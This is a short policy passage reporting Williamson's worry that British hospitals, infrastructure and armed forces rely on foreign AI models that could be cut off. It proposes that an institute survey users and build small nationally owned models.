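Williamson also worries about British hospitals, infrastructure and armed forces relying on AI that somebody else can switch off, which is a problem the institute could focus on. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The institute can't match the big AI companies' budgets, so he suggests building smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. It could first ask a sample of hospitals and power companies which foreign models they use, how long they could manage without them, and whether a small British model could do the same job. If most said a small model couldn't, such models might still help start-ups, but hospitals would need another way to reduce the risk.
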